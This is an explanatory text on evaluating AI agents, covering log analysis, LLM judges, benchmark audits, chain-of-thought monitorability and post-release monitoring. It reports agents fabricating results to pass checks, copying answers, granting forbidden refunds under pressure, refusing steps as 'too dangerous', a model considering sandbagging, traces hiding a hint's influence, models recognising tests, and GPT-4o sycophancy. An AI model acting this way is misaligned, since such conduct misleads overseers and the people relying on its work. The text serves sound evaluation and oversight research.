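Evaluators read some logs closely to narrow the question. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends including passes, failures and tasks with mixed results. It also suggests checking successful runs that finished suspiciously quickly, which may have used a shortcut, and runs that stopped near a limit, which may point to a broken tool. Evaluators should read some logs in full but can cover more by reading only the beginning and end of others.

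Their example shows why reading the logs comes before automating the search. An agent did worse than expected on a set of security challenges, and its logs showed that it had declined some steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in many different ways. A language model can recognise more of them if it has a clear rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a log contains the behaviour.

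The shop's first rubric might count a log as a match if the agent issued the same split as the example and no earlier tool result contained that split. After reading a few logs, the staff might notice that some customers state the split themselves, so the rubric would also have to check that no earlier customer message contained it. A language model can then apply the finished rubric to every log.

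As with any LLM judge, people should then check a sample of the scan's results on fresh logs. Precision is the share of flagged logs that are real cases, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of real cases that the scan flags.

Finally, the evaluator compares how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues found tool errors in 98% of the runs that solved nothing and in all of the runs that solved at least part of the problem, so tool errors don't explain which runs failed. On CORE-Bench, agents broke an explicit instruction in 63% of failed runs and 28% of successful ones, so breaking instructions is a more plausible cause of failure. To confirm this, the evaluator would have to restore a run to the moment before the mistake, correct the mistake and see whether the agent then succeeded, which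 Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to do.

### The τ-bench airline study

Kirgis and colleagues used this procedure on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, with logs from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and for tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. Either pattern suggests that the task is faulty.

They then gave two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instructions, log and answer key for failed runs. Under the rubric, the agent was at fault if it had clearly broken the airline's policy or ignored the customer's main request. Otherwise, the judges checked whether the answer key contradicted the policy or the database, or whether the instructions had more than one reasonable reading. After the judges produced an initial list, people checked each task and settled on the 25 faulty ones described earlier.

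Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated it by nearly half. This assumes that agents would do as well on repaired versions of those tasks as on the rest. If the repaired tasks were harder, the understatement would be smaller.

They also compared their list with those of the two judges and with the separate audit by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon:

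| Auditor | Tasks flagged | Also on the Kirgis team's list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

The judges missed very little, but one flagged 12 tasks that the team considered sound and the other flagged 9. The two groups of people disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks, so the human labels are uncertain too. The comparison may also make the judges look more accurate than they are, because the team had the judges' list before it made its own decisions.

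The earlier finding that GPT-4 Turbo gave in to persistent customers far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash came from a second scan, which covered 13 of the sound tasks. An agent counted as giving in only if it granted something the policy forbade after the customer had pressed for it. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some agents would probably perform catastrophically badly with real customers who push back, but 13 tasks with simulated customers are weak evidence for that.

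### Three objections to log analysis

Many of the problems that logs reveal are faults in the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues argue that careful design can't prevent them all, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Log analysis also helps show what needs repair. They cite one security evaluation in which researchers at the nonprofit Transluce raised performance by 10% by installing missing Python packages. Once a team knows about such a fault, it can usually write an ordinary automated check for it instead of searching the logs again.

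Others argue that only the outcome matters, and that evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent reaches it. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do in use, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the situation changed slightly. The copied refund would be wrong if the payment were split differently. But if an unusual route would work just as well for real customers, the shop has no reason to reject the pass.

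The third objection is that log analysis depends on unreliable language models, and that the money would be better spent on more trials. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a finished log is easier than completing the whole task, and that it costs less. At each step, an agent's model processes the conversation so far. If the conversation grows evenly over 50 steps, the model processes about 25 times as much text as a judge that processes the finished log once, although caching can reduce the cost of repeated text.

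This objection has some force, since the judges' precision was 66% and 73%. A team can use such judges to choose logs for people to read, but it shouldn't publish their counts without checking them. More trials wouldn't have solved the problem on τ-bench, however, because a correct agent fails every time if the task's answer key is wrong.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a project to run many agents under the same conditions. Kapoor and colleagues did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and used GPT-5 to scan 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks.

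The scan revealed a serious error in τ-bench's official code. One of its scaffolds put sample conversations in the prompt to show the model what to do, and the file of samples contained tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold before they discovered this, and they had to discard all the results. They believe they would have published inflated scores if they had not found the error.

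On AssistantBench, which tests web research, they found eight cases in which an agent came across the answer in a copy of the benchmark on the Hugging Face website or in a research paper. In at least two of those cases, the agent continued the task without using the answer, so a rubric that flagged every visit to such a page would wrongly mark some runs as cheating. On CORE-Bench, an agent that couldn't get a script to run edited the file to insert made-up results.

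The airline logs contained expensive mistakes. One agent refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions allowed $100, and another charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000. A benchmark that scores only success gives these runs the same zero as an agent that does nothing. The examples come from the scaffold with the leaked tasks, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it would happen with a sound scaffold.

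Some of the patterns also depend on how the team wrote its rubrics. On AssistantBench, the scan found an obstacle such as a browser crash in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. But the rubric flagged only runs that had ended without a final answer, which partly explains the link with failure.

People checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged logs for three of the rubrics and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases the scan had missed, because that would have meant searching long logs for behaviour nobody had flagged. The count of eight leaked answers is therefore probably a minimum.

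### Four checks on a recorded pass

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin and colleagues apply the same four checks to every recorded score:

1. **Grading:** the benchmark's own grader, run again on the saved output, has to confirm the pass.
2. **Origin of the answer:** the correct values have to appear in something the agent read or in the output of commands it ran. A language model votes three times on unclear cases.
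3. **Honesty:** the agent's closing claim must not seriously misstate what the second grading found.
4. **Stability:** five repeat runs have to stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

They tested five agent configurations, each with a different model, on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks from 11 professional fields. The stability check covered 50 of these tasks, on which the benchmark had recorded 84 passes. Of those passes, 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. The share ranged from 1 of 13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 8 of 20 for Claude Opus 5, but the samples are too small to rank the models.

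One of the rejected passes came from a medical task in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to compute a value but copied it from the prompt, much like the agent in the shop example. It originally got a perfect score, but it scored zero in two of the five repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a task on pricing stock options with 60 values, all traceable to a source, and passed again in all five repeats.

Sediqin and colleagues also applied the checks to public runs from Terminal-Bench, where 42.2% of recorded passes survived. The table shows how many passes remain as the checks accumulate:

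| Passes remaining | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the benchmark | 84 | 180 |
| After the grading check | 50 | 156 |
| After the stability check as well | 34 | 90 |
| After all four checks | 19 | 76 |

This strict standard counts missing evidence as a failure, so agents may have earned some or all of the other 77% of their passes on Agents' Last Exam. For ten of the 84 passes, the grader couldn't run again outside the original environment. Excluding those ten raises the share that clears every check to 25.7%.

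Requiring stability is stricter still, because an agent that completes a task properly 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five repeats. That risk is useful to know before relying on the agent, but a failure on a repeat doesn't make the recorded pass less genuine. The stability results also varied between sets of runs. For Sonnet 4.6, 25% of 87 tasks changed band in one set, and 46% of a 50-task subset did so in another.

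The checks are too lenient in other ways. Sediqin and colleagues tested the second check by planting unearned answers in clean runs. It caught 36 of the 38 planted answers that had no source in the run, but only 2 of the 45 that the agent's own code had written. The stability check compares the repeats only with each other, so one of the 19 surviving passes is for a task on which all five repeats scored zero.

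The separate results are more useful to the shop than the combined figure because each problem needs a different response. If a second grading disagrees with the first, someone needs to examine the grader, whereas an unstable task needs more trials. The check on where the answer came from is also easy to adapt to refunds, because ordinary code can verify, without a language model, that the agent retrieved the payment record before it issued the refund.

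### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose the shop scans 1,000 logs for cases where the agent revealed another customer's address, and 20 of them contain such a leak. The scanner has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 18 of the 20. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 logs without a leak. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are correct.

A validation test can hide this problem. If the shop had tested the scanner on 100 leaks and 100 harmless logs, it would have seen 90 correct flags and 5 false ones, a precision of about 95%. The scanner is equally accurate in real use, but leaks are much rarer there than in the test, so a larger share of its flags are false. The shop should measure sensitivity and specificity in the test, then use them to calculate precision at a realistic rate of leaks.

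The raw count of 67 flags also overstates the leak rate, giving 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. The correction for judge errors described earlier gives the true rate only if the shop knows the judge's specificity almost exactly. If it used 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 0.8%.

The scanner still saves a lot of work. If a log takes ten minutes to read, staff can check the 67 flags in about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 logs. Requiring a second judge to agree would reduce the number of flags further, but the benefit is limited because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the τ-bench audit, GPT-5 also raised seven of Claude's nine false alarms, so requiring both models to flag a task would have raised precision only from 73% for Claude alone to 76%.

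Missed cases are harder to find. The other two leaks are in the 933 unflagged logs, and a random sample of 100 of those logs has only about a one in five chance of including either. The shop can learn more by planting known leaks in copies of harmless logs, as Sediqin and colleagues did with unearned answers, and counting how many the scanner finds. The planted leaks should vary in form, because a scanner may catch an address in a message to the customer but miss one in an attached file.

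### When the logs are too long to read

A refund conversation takes minutes to read, but the log of a long task can be too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent carried out a machine-learning study and wrote a paper about it. The run produced almost 13 million tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 650 hours to read them all. The main agent also delegated work 79 times to other agents, which generated 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's messages would miss most of what happened.

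A log may also be too long for an automated scanner's judge to read in one go, and splitting it can separate an action from the information that justified it. To decide that a refund was copied, for example, the judge has to check that the payment split appeared nowhere earlier in the log. A judge given only the second half of the conversation could wrongly flag an agent that had looked up the order in the first half.

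Pilditch and colleagues' software handles this in stages. Ordinary code first extracts recorded events, such as the human operator's messages and the points where the scaffold summarised the conversation to save space. Language models then divide the run into phases and label each one, with a link to the original text so that a reviewer can check it. In the machine-learning study, the labels showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to develop hypotheses, a pattern that a reader of the finished paper might have missed.

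The labels can still be wrong, because the software classifies the helper agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that agreement between judges doesn't show that a label is correct, and that the findings can depend on which judge, rubric and unit of analysis the analyst chooses. They recommend storing these choices with the logs so that someone else can repeat the analysis and test whether a different choice would change the result.

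## How far a written reasoning trace can be trusted

A log may also contain a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an action or answer. Researchers often call it a chain of thought. Suppose the shop's agent writes "Identity verified, proceed with refund" in its trace just before refunding the kettle, but the tool records for that trial contain no postcode check.

A line like that would be good evidence in an ordinary program's log. The developer puts the instruction that prints it after the check, so the line appears only if the check has run. A model can write the same line without running the check, so the shop needs other reasons to believe it.

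### Visible, faithful or monitorable

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish several properties that people often confuse. A trace is visible if someone outside the model can read it in some form. It is faithful if its content reflects the computation that produced the model's output. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular reader, human or machine, can detect it from the trace or the output more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer.

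A trace can be useful to a monitor without being completely faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but any reader who knows that fact can follow it. A trace can also record the model's reasoning accurately, but the reader may lack the expertise to spot a mistake in it. Guan's team at OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, and considers full faithfulness too strict a requirement and very hard or impossible to measure.

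### What reaches the reader

The shop may not receive the trace as the model wrote it. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, shown here with an invented version of the kettle refund:

| Level | What the shop might see |
|---|---|
| Internal computation | The numerical activity inside the model, which requires access to the model itself |
| Raw trace | "No postcode yet. Account shows 'verified', probably enough? Identity verified, proceed with refund." |
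| Provider's summary | "Confirmed the customer's identity and calculated the refund." |
| Explanation for the user | "I've checked your details and refunded your £40." |

The summary omits both the doubt in the raw trace and the clue to its cause. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hedging and self-correction, add unsupported claims, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation for the user may be written to be clear or persuasive rather than accurate. Li and colleagues did not measure these effects, since their experiments used only raw traces and internal activity.

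Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its raw trace. OpenAI gives developers summaries instead, and sometimes even those are missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Outside evaluators sometimes get more access. The institute also examined Astra's raw reasoning, but another evaluator, Apollo Research, had no access to the traces of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For each trial, the shop should record whether it received a raw trace or a summary, and whether any part was missing. An empty field may mean that the provider returned nothing, even though the model wrote a long trace.

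### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers can test whether a trace leaves out something that affected the model's answer. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a misleading hint, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong option. If the model switches to that option but its trace never mentions the professor, the trace has probably left out the hint's effect on the answer.

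Anthropic ran such experiments in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the models often failed to mention the hint, with rates of acknowledgement as low as 25%. Both models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint:

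| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of these responses |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About a third of the answers contained a reference to the hint, compared with 88% of the traces. The share of cases in which only the trace contained one ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

These figures are approximate. The search counted common words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a trace that has nothing to do with the hint. It also included every response that matched the hint's wrong answer, although a model would sometimes have chosen that answer anyway. Results in this kind of study depend heavily on the method of detection. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 69.7% of the traces were faithful under one way of classifying them and 82.6% under another.

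*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. In one example, a model was asked whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it wrote that the coin would probably sink or get stuck, and answered no. With a professor's hint, it wrote that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and answered yes. The second trace never mentions the professor, but its steps lead to the answer, so it may accurately record the model's route while omitting why the model took it. This is a fair objection to counting every silent trace as false, but it doesn't help an auditor of the refund agent much, because the auditor needs to know what made the agent take the wrong route.

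### Right answers with wrong working

A trace can also contain errors when its final answer is correct. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with artificial arithmetic problems about quantities such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh. The program that generates each problem also determines which quantities each step should use, so it can check every line of a solution. They trained small language models only on correct solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

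| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, about half of these invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. Most of the mistakes in them were steps that used the wrong quantity. In the refund task, an agent would make the same kind of mistake if it took the £10 voucher payment from the wrong order, where the amount was also £10, and a reader who checked only the sums would miss it.

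In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that belonged to different problems. The model correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, although every trace it wrote was invalid. A model trained to write no trace scored 88%, so the mismatched traces probably did not help.

The models were tiny by current standards, and the study did not test faithfulness. An invalid trace could accurately record flawed reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Still, the traces became unreliable on problems harder than those in training, which suggests that if the shop has found its agent's traces accurate on simple refunds, it should check again before relying on them for complicated ones.

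### When judges read the traces

Li and colleagues ran two studies to show that whether monitoring succeeds or fails doesn't settle whether a trace is faithful. In the first, they asked a small DeepSeek model whether pieces of code had security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, trace, final answer and reference answer, then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

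On 59 new cases, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. The gap is only about six cases and may be due to chance, but the jury did no better than that rule even though it had the reference answer. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It accepted one analysis in which null characters hidden in a piece of text supposedly make a program reserve too little memory. They would not, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

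The task was hard but possible, since a human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades. Newer judges might do better, but even a perfect jury would have measured only whether the analysis was correct. A trace can faithfully record bad reasoning, so the jury's failure is not evidence that the traces were unfaithful. When the researchers suppressed one pattern of internal activity linked to identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This modestly supports the idea that this part of the written reasoning had a counterpart inside the model.

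In the second study, a professor's supposed endorsement led the DeepSeek model to change some correct answers to wrong ones. A GPT-5.4 monitor was given the question, trace, final answer and correct answer for 22 cases, including 11 in which the model had changed its answer, and classified all 22 correctly. The final answer matched the professor's in every changed case and was correct in all the others, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The test therefore didn't show that the trace helped.

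About 73% of the traces in this study mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't show how the endorsement affected the computation. The researchers tried seven ways to locate a compact part of the network responsible for the change and found none. The cause may be spread across the network, or their methods may have missed it. The monitor's perfect score doesn't measure whether the traces faithfully describe the computation.

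### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

The shop can avoid the problem in the second study by comparing monitors that see different things. Guan and colleagues built a set of tests at OpenAI in 2025 that does this. One monitor sees only the trace, another only the actions and outputs, and a third sees everything. The tests are of three types:

- **Intervention.** The tester changes one input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
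- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** A separate check establishes something about the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to detect it.

The score is roughly sensitivity multiplied by specificity, so a monitor that flags every run scores zero, and one that flags half of them at random scores 0.25. In the tests, longer traces have generally been easier to monitor, and monitors with access to the trace have done substantially better than those that see only actions. Factors other than length also matter. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces than a comparable Gemma model but was about as easy to monitor.

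In the newest results, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra writes shorter ones and sometimes almost nothing. Most of the gap disappears when traces of equal length are compared. In one test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the trace gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that opinion. Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's, but a monitor that saw the traces, actions and answers together still generally did worse on Astra.

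Intervention tests also have a statistical limit. Suppose the agent grants a late refund in 20% of runs, and in 50% when the customer's record carries a "valued customer" note. Of every 100 refunds granted with the note, about 40 might have happened anyway, and at least 60 depend on it. If a monitor flags 45 of the 100, it may have caught 45 of those 60 (75%), or only 5 of them (8%) if it also flagged all 40 of the others. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the suite's original measure of sensitivity always gives the higher figure, and recommends reporting both. The two figures are equal if the behaviour never occurs without the change, so the shop should choose cases like that where it can.

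### Why evaluators still read traces

The best reason to read traces is that they can reveal an agent's intention before it acts, or even if it never does. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. A record of its actions alone would not have shown that it had considered this. Traces can also help distinguish a deliberate failure from an honest mistake. OpenAI uses them for this, and monitors them to catch agents that cheat on tasks.

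The opposing view is that a trace is weak evidence of why something happened, since it may omit the real cause or give a wrong one. The hint experiments support this, and Puduppully and colleagues add that a trace may look like sound reasoning when it isn't. The two views are compatible if evaluators use traces to find things to investigate. An explicit plan to skip an identity check is worth investigating even if many other traces omit such plans, but the absence of a plan shouldn't reassure evaluators. Training pressure on traces can also make them less informative, which is why OpenAI says it tries to avoid strong pressure of this kind.

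### A refund with no identity check

The shop can now return to the kettle trial, whose log contains the following:

| Part of the log | Content |
|---|---|
| Order record | Order 1047, £30 by card and £10 by voucher, account status "verified" |
| Raw trace | "No postcode yet. Account shows 'verified', probably enough? Identity verified, proceed with refund." |
| Tool calls | Order lookup, policy lookup, refund of £30, refund of £10 |
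| Final state | £30 back on the card and £10 on the voucher |

The trace suggests two things to check: whether a postcode check took place, and whether the account status had anything to do with it.

Tool records and the final state show what happened. The log has no call to the postcode tool, but a fault in the scaffold could have lost the entry, so the shop also checks the postcode service's own records, which contain no request either. The refunds are correct, but the agent issued them without the required check, so the trial fails regardless of the sentence in the trace. If the trace had instead contained a plan to skip the check, but the agent had then done the check properly, the trial would pass, though the shop would have a good reason to run more trials of that task.

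To test whether the "verified" status contributes to the fault, the shop runs 20 trials with the status in the customer's record and 20 without it, keeping everything else the same. Suppose the agent skips the postcode check in 12 of the trials with the status and 2 of those without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time, so the status very probably contributes to the fault. At £0.20 per conversation, the test costs £8. The shop can then rename the field, since "verified" means only that the customer once confirmed an email address, and have the scaffold block refunds until the postcode check succeeds.

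Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which links in their argument they have tested and which they have assumed. The shop has established that the agent skipped the check, and the rerun gives good evidence that the account status makes this more likely. The trace suggests that the model treated the status as proof of identity, but this is still an assumption, because the rerun does not show how the model used the status.

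The shop also can't treat a trace's failure to mention a cause as evidence that the cause was absent. Models can now do a lot of work without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a trace, Astra had a 50% time horizon of about 31 minutes on competition mathematics problems, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Suppose that 5 of the 12 trials in which the shop's agent skipped the check have traces that never mention the account status. The trials without the status suggest that only about two of the 12 failures would have happened anyway, so the status probably played a part in at least three of those five.

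## Evaluating the agent after release

Suppose the shop renames the misleading "verified" field, adds the block on refunds and releases its agent. The test results describe one configuration of the agent when it was tested. Afterwards, the provider may change the model, the shop will change its products and policies, and customers will ask for things that no task covers. A conventional pipeline would test the agent again only when a developer changed the code.

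### What can change without a new release

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives, from concept drift, a change in the right response to the same input. A shop sees data drift when more customers start paying with gift vouchers. Shortening its return period from 30 days to 14 causes concept drift, because a refund on day 20 used to be correct and is now a mistake.

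Data drift can lower the success rate of an agent that hasn't changed. Suppose 84% of live requests are simple, and the agent always handles them correctly, while the other 16% are complicated, and it handles half of them correctly. Its success rate is then 92%. If the share of complicated requests rises to 22%, its success rate falls to 89%.

Changes to the model are harder to see. A team normally chooses when to adopt a new version of a software library, but a hosted model can change while its name and address stay the same (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer hosted models) for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Their method uses short prompts on which the model's top tokens are so nearly tied that repeated requests at temperature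 0 return more than one of them. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one comes back. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of the eight changes, a redirect of requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

Most of these endpoints were cheap, so the rate may not apply to leading commercial models. The method also can't show whether a change is for the better or the worse. But hourly checks would cost only about $0.52 a year for each of these endpoints, so the shop could use them to decide when to run its full suite.

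Providers offer dated model names as fixed versions, but the system behind a dated name can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, repeatedly sent one prompt to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They recorded the "fingerprint" that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the system that produced it. Each of the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. A new fingerprint may reflect only different hardware or serving software, so the result doesn't show that the answers changed. But the shop can't use the fingerprint to confirm that today's system is the one it tested.

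A model's behaviour can also change greatly while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to simulated users with delusional beliefs. In August 2025, harmful behaviours such as flattery were about ten times as common as helpful ones in ChatGPT-5's responses through OpenAI's developer interface. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and different teams ran the two sets of tests, so differences in method may explain part of the gap.

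Ordinary monitoring of errors and response times doesn't detect this kind of change, because every request still returns an answer. In an example from *AI Assurance* (2026), a travel assistant starts to ignore one of its instructions after an unannounced model update, and weeks pass before anyone connects this with falling satisfaction scores. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that teams take between a day and several weeks to detect such changes.

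### Models that recognise a test

Test results may also fail to predict live behaviour because some models can detect that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were tests. Given one random record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often models would recognise a test unprompted, because the study asked the models directly. That limit assumes the models answered honestly.

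Models mention such suspicions much less often. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that, for 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of reasoning traces in each condition treated the task as a test. Models may recognise tests more often than these figures show, since they can do so without writing about it.

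The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. A good result on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence about live behaviour than its margin of error suggests, and running more trials of the same test won't help. The shop can base its test tasks on real conversations to make them more realistic, and compare test scores with live scores on the same kinds of request. If the live scores are lower, the agent may have recognised the tests, but the gap could also arise because real customers behave differently from simulated ones.

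### How three changes made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model:

| Released | Change | Checks before release | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Internal evaluations showed slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks | 7 April |
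| 26 March | Cleared old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug repeated this on every later turn | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff | 10 April |
| 16 April | Told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | Several weeks of internal testing, with no regressions in the evaluations Anthropic ran | 20 April |

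The change of 4 March was a deliberate compromise. The tests had measured a small loss of ability, but they couldn't show how much users would mind it. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. After more complaints, the company restored the higher effort.

The 26 March change contained an ordinary software bug. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had made earlier edits and tool calls, so users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

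A test that runs a task from start to finish without a break would never trigger this bug. A conventional test could have caught it by moving the test's clock forward by an hour, sending three messages and checking that the third request still contains the reasoning from the first.

The change of 16 April passed its evaluations because they were too narrow. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the agent's standing instructions to measure the effect of each one (a method called ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the length limits. Its account doesn't give the number of trials or a margin of error. The shop would need about 44 trials of each of its 50 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss.

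Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Neither staff use nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic says it was able to diagnose them because users sent in reports, including specific examples that others could reproduce.

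Anthropic now says it will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the standing instructions, continue its ablations, and apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for. It will put changes that might make the agent less capable through a waiting period and a gradual release, and more staff will use the exact public version. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the related code. In a retrospective test with that extra context, Opus 4.7 found the March bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

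### Two cases from 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers behind its models in August and September 2025. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. Even if all those requests had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

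As in 2026, users noticed the decline before the tests detected it. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on its production systems. A test on a separate server would have missed the routing fault.

OpenAI had a different problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company's evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed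 the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update completely three days later.

User approval was a poor measure here because a flattering model tends to please people. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the update, which it believes contributed to the problem. The shop could make the same mistake, since customers would give high ratings to an agent that granted every refund. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural concerns even when the metrics are good.

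### Methods for monitoring a live agent

Anthropic recommends combining several methods, because each one misses some problems that another will catch. For the refund agent, the main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks on a schedule | Changes in the model or scaffold | New kinds of request, and conditions that no task includes |
| Release to a small share of customers | Severe faults, before most customers encounter them | Small losses and rare faults |
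| Live comparison of two versions | The effect of a change on real customers | Drift that affects both versions, and harm that the chosen measure doesn't reflect |
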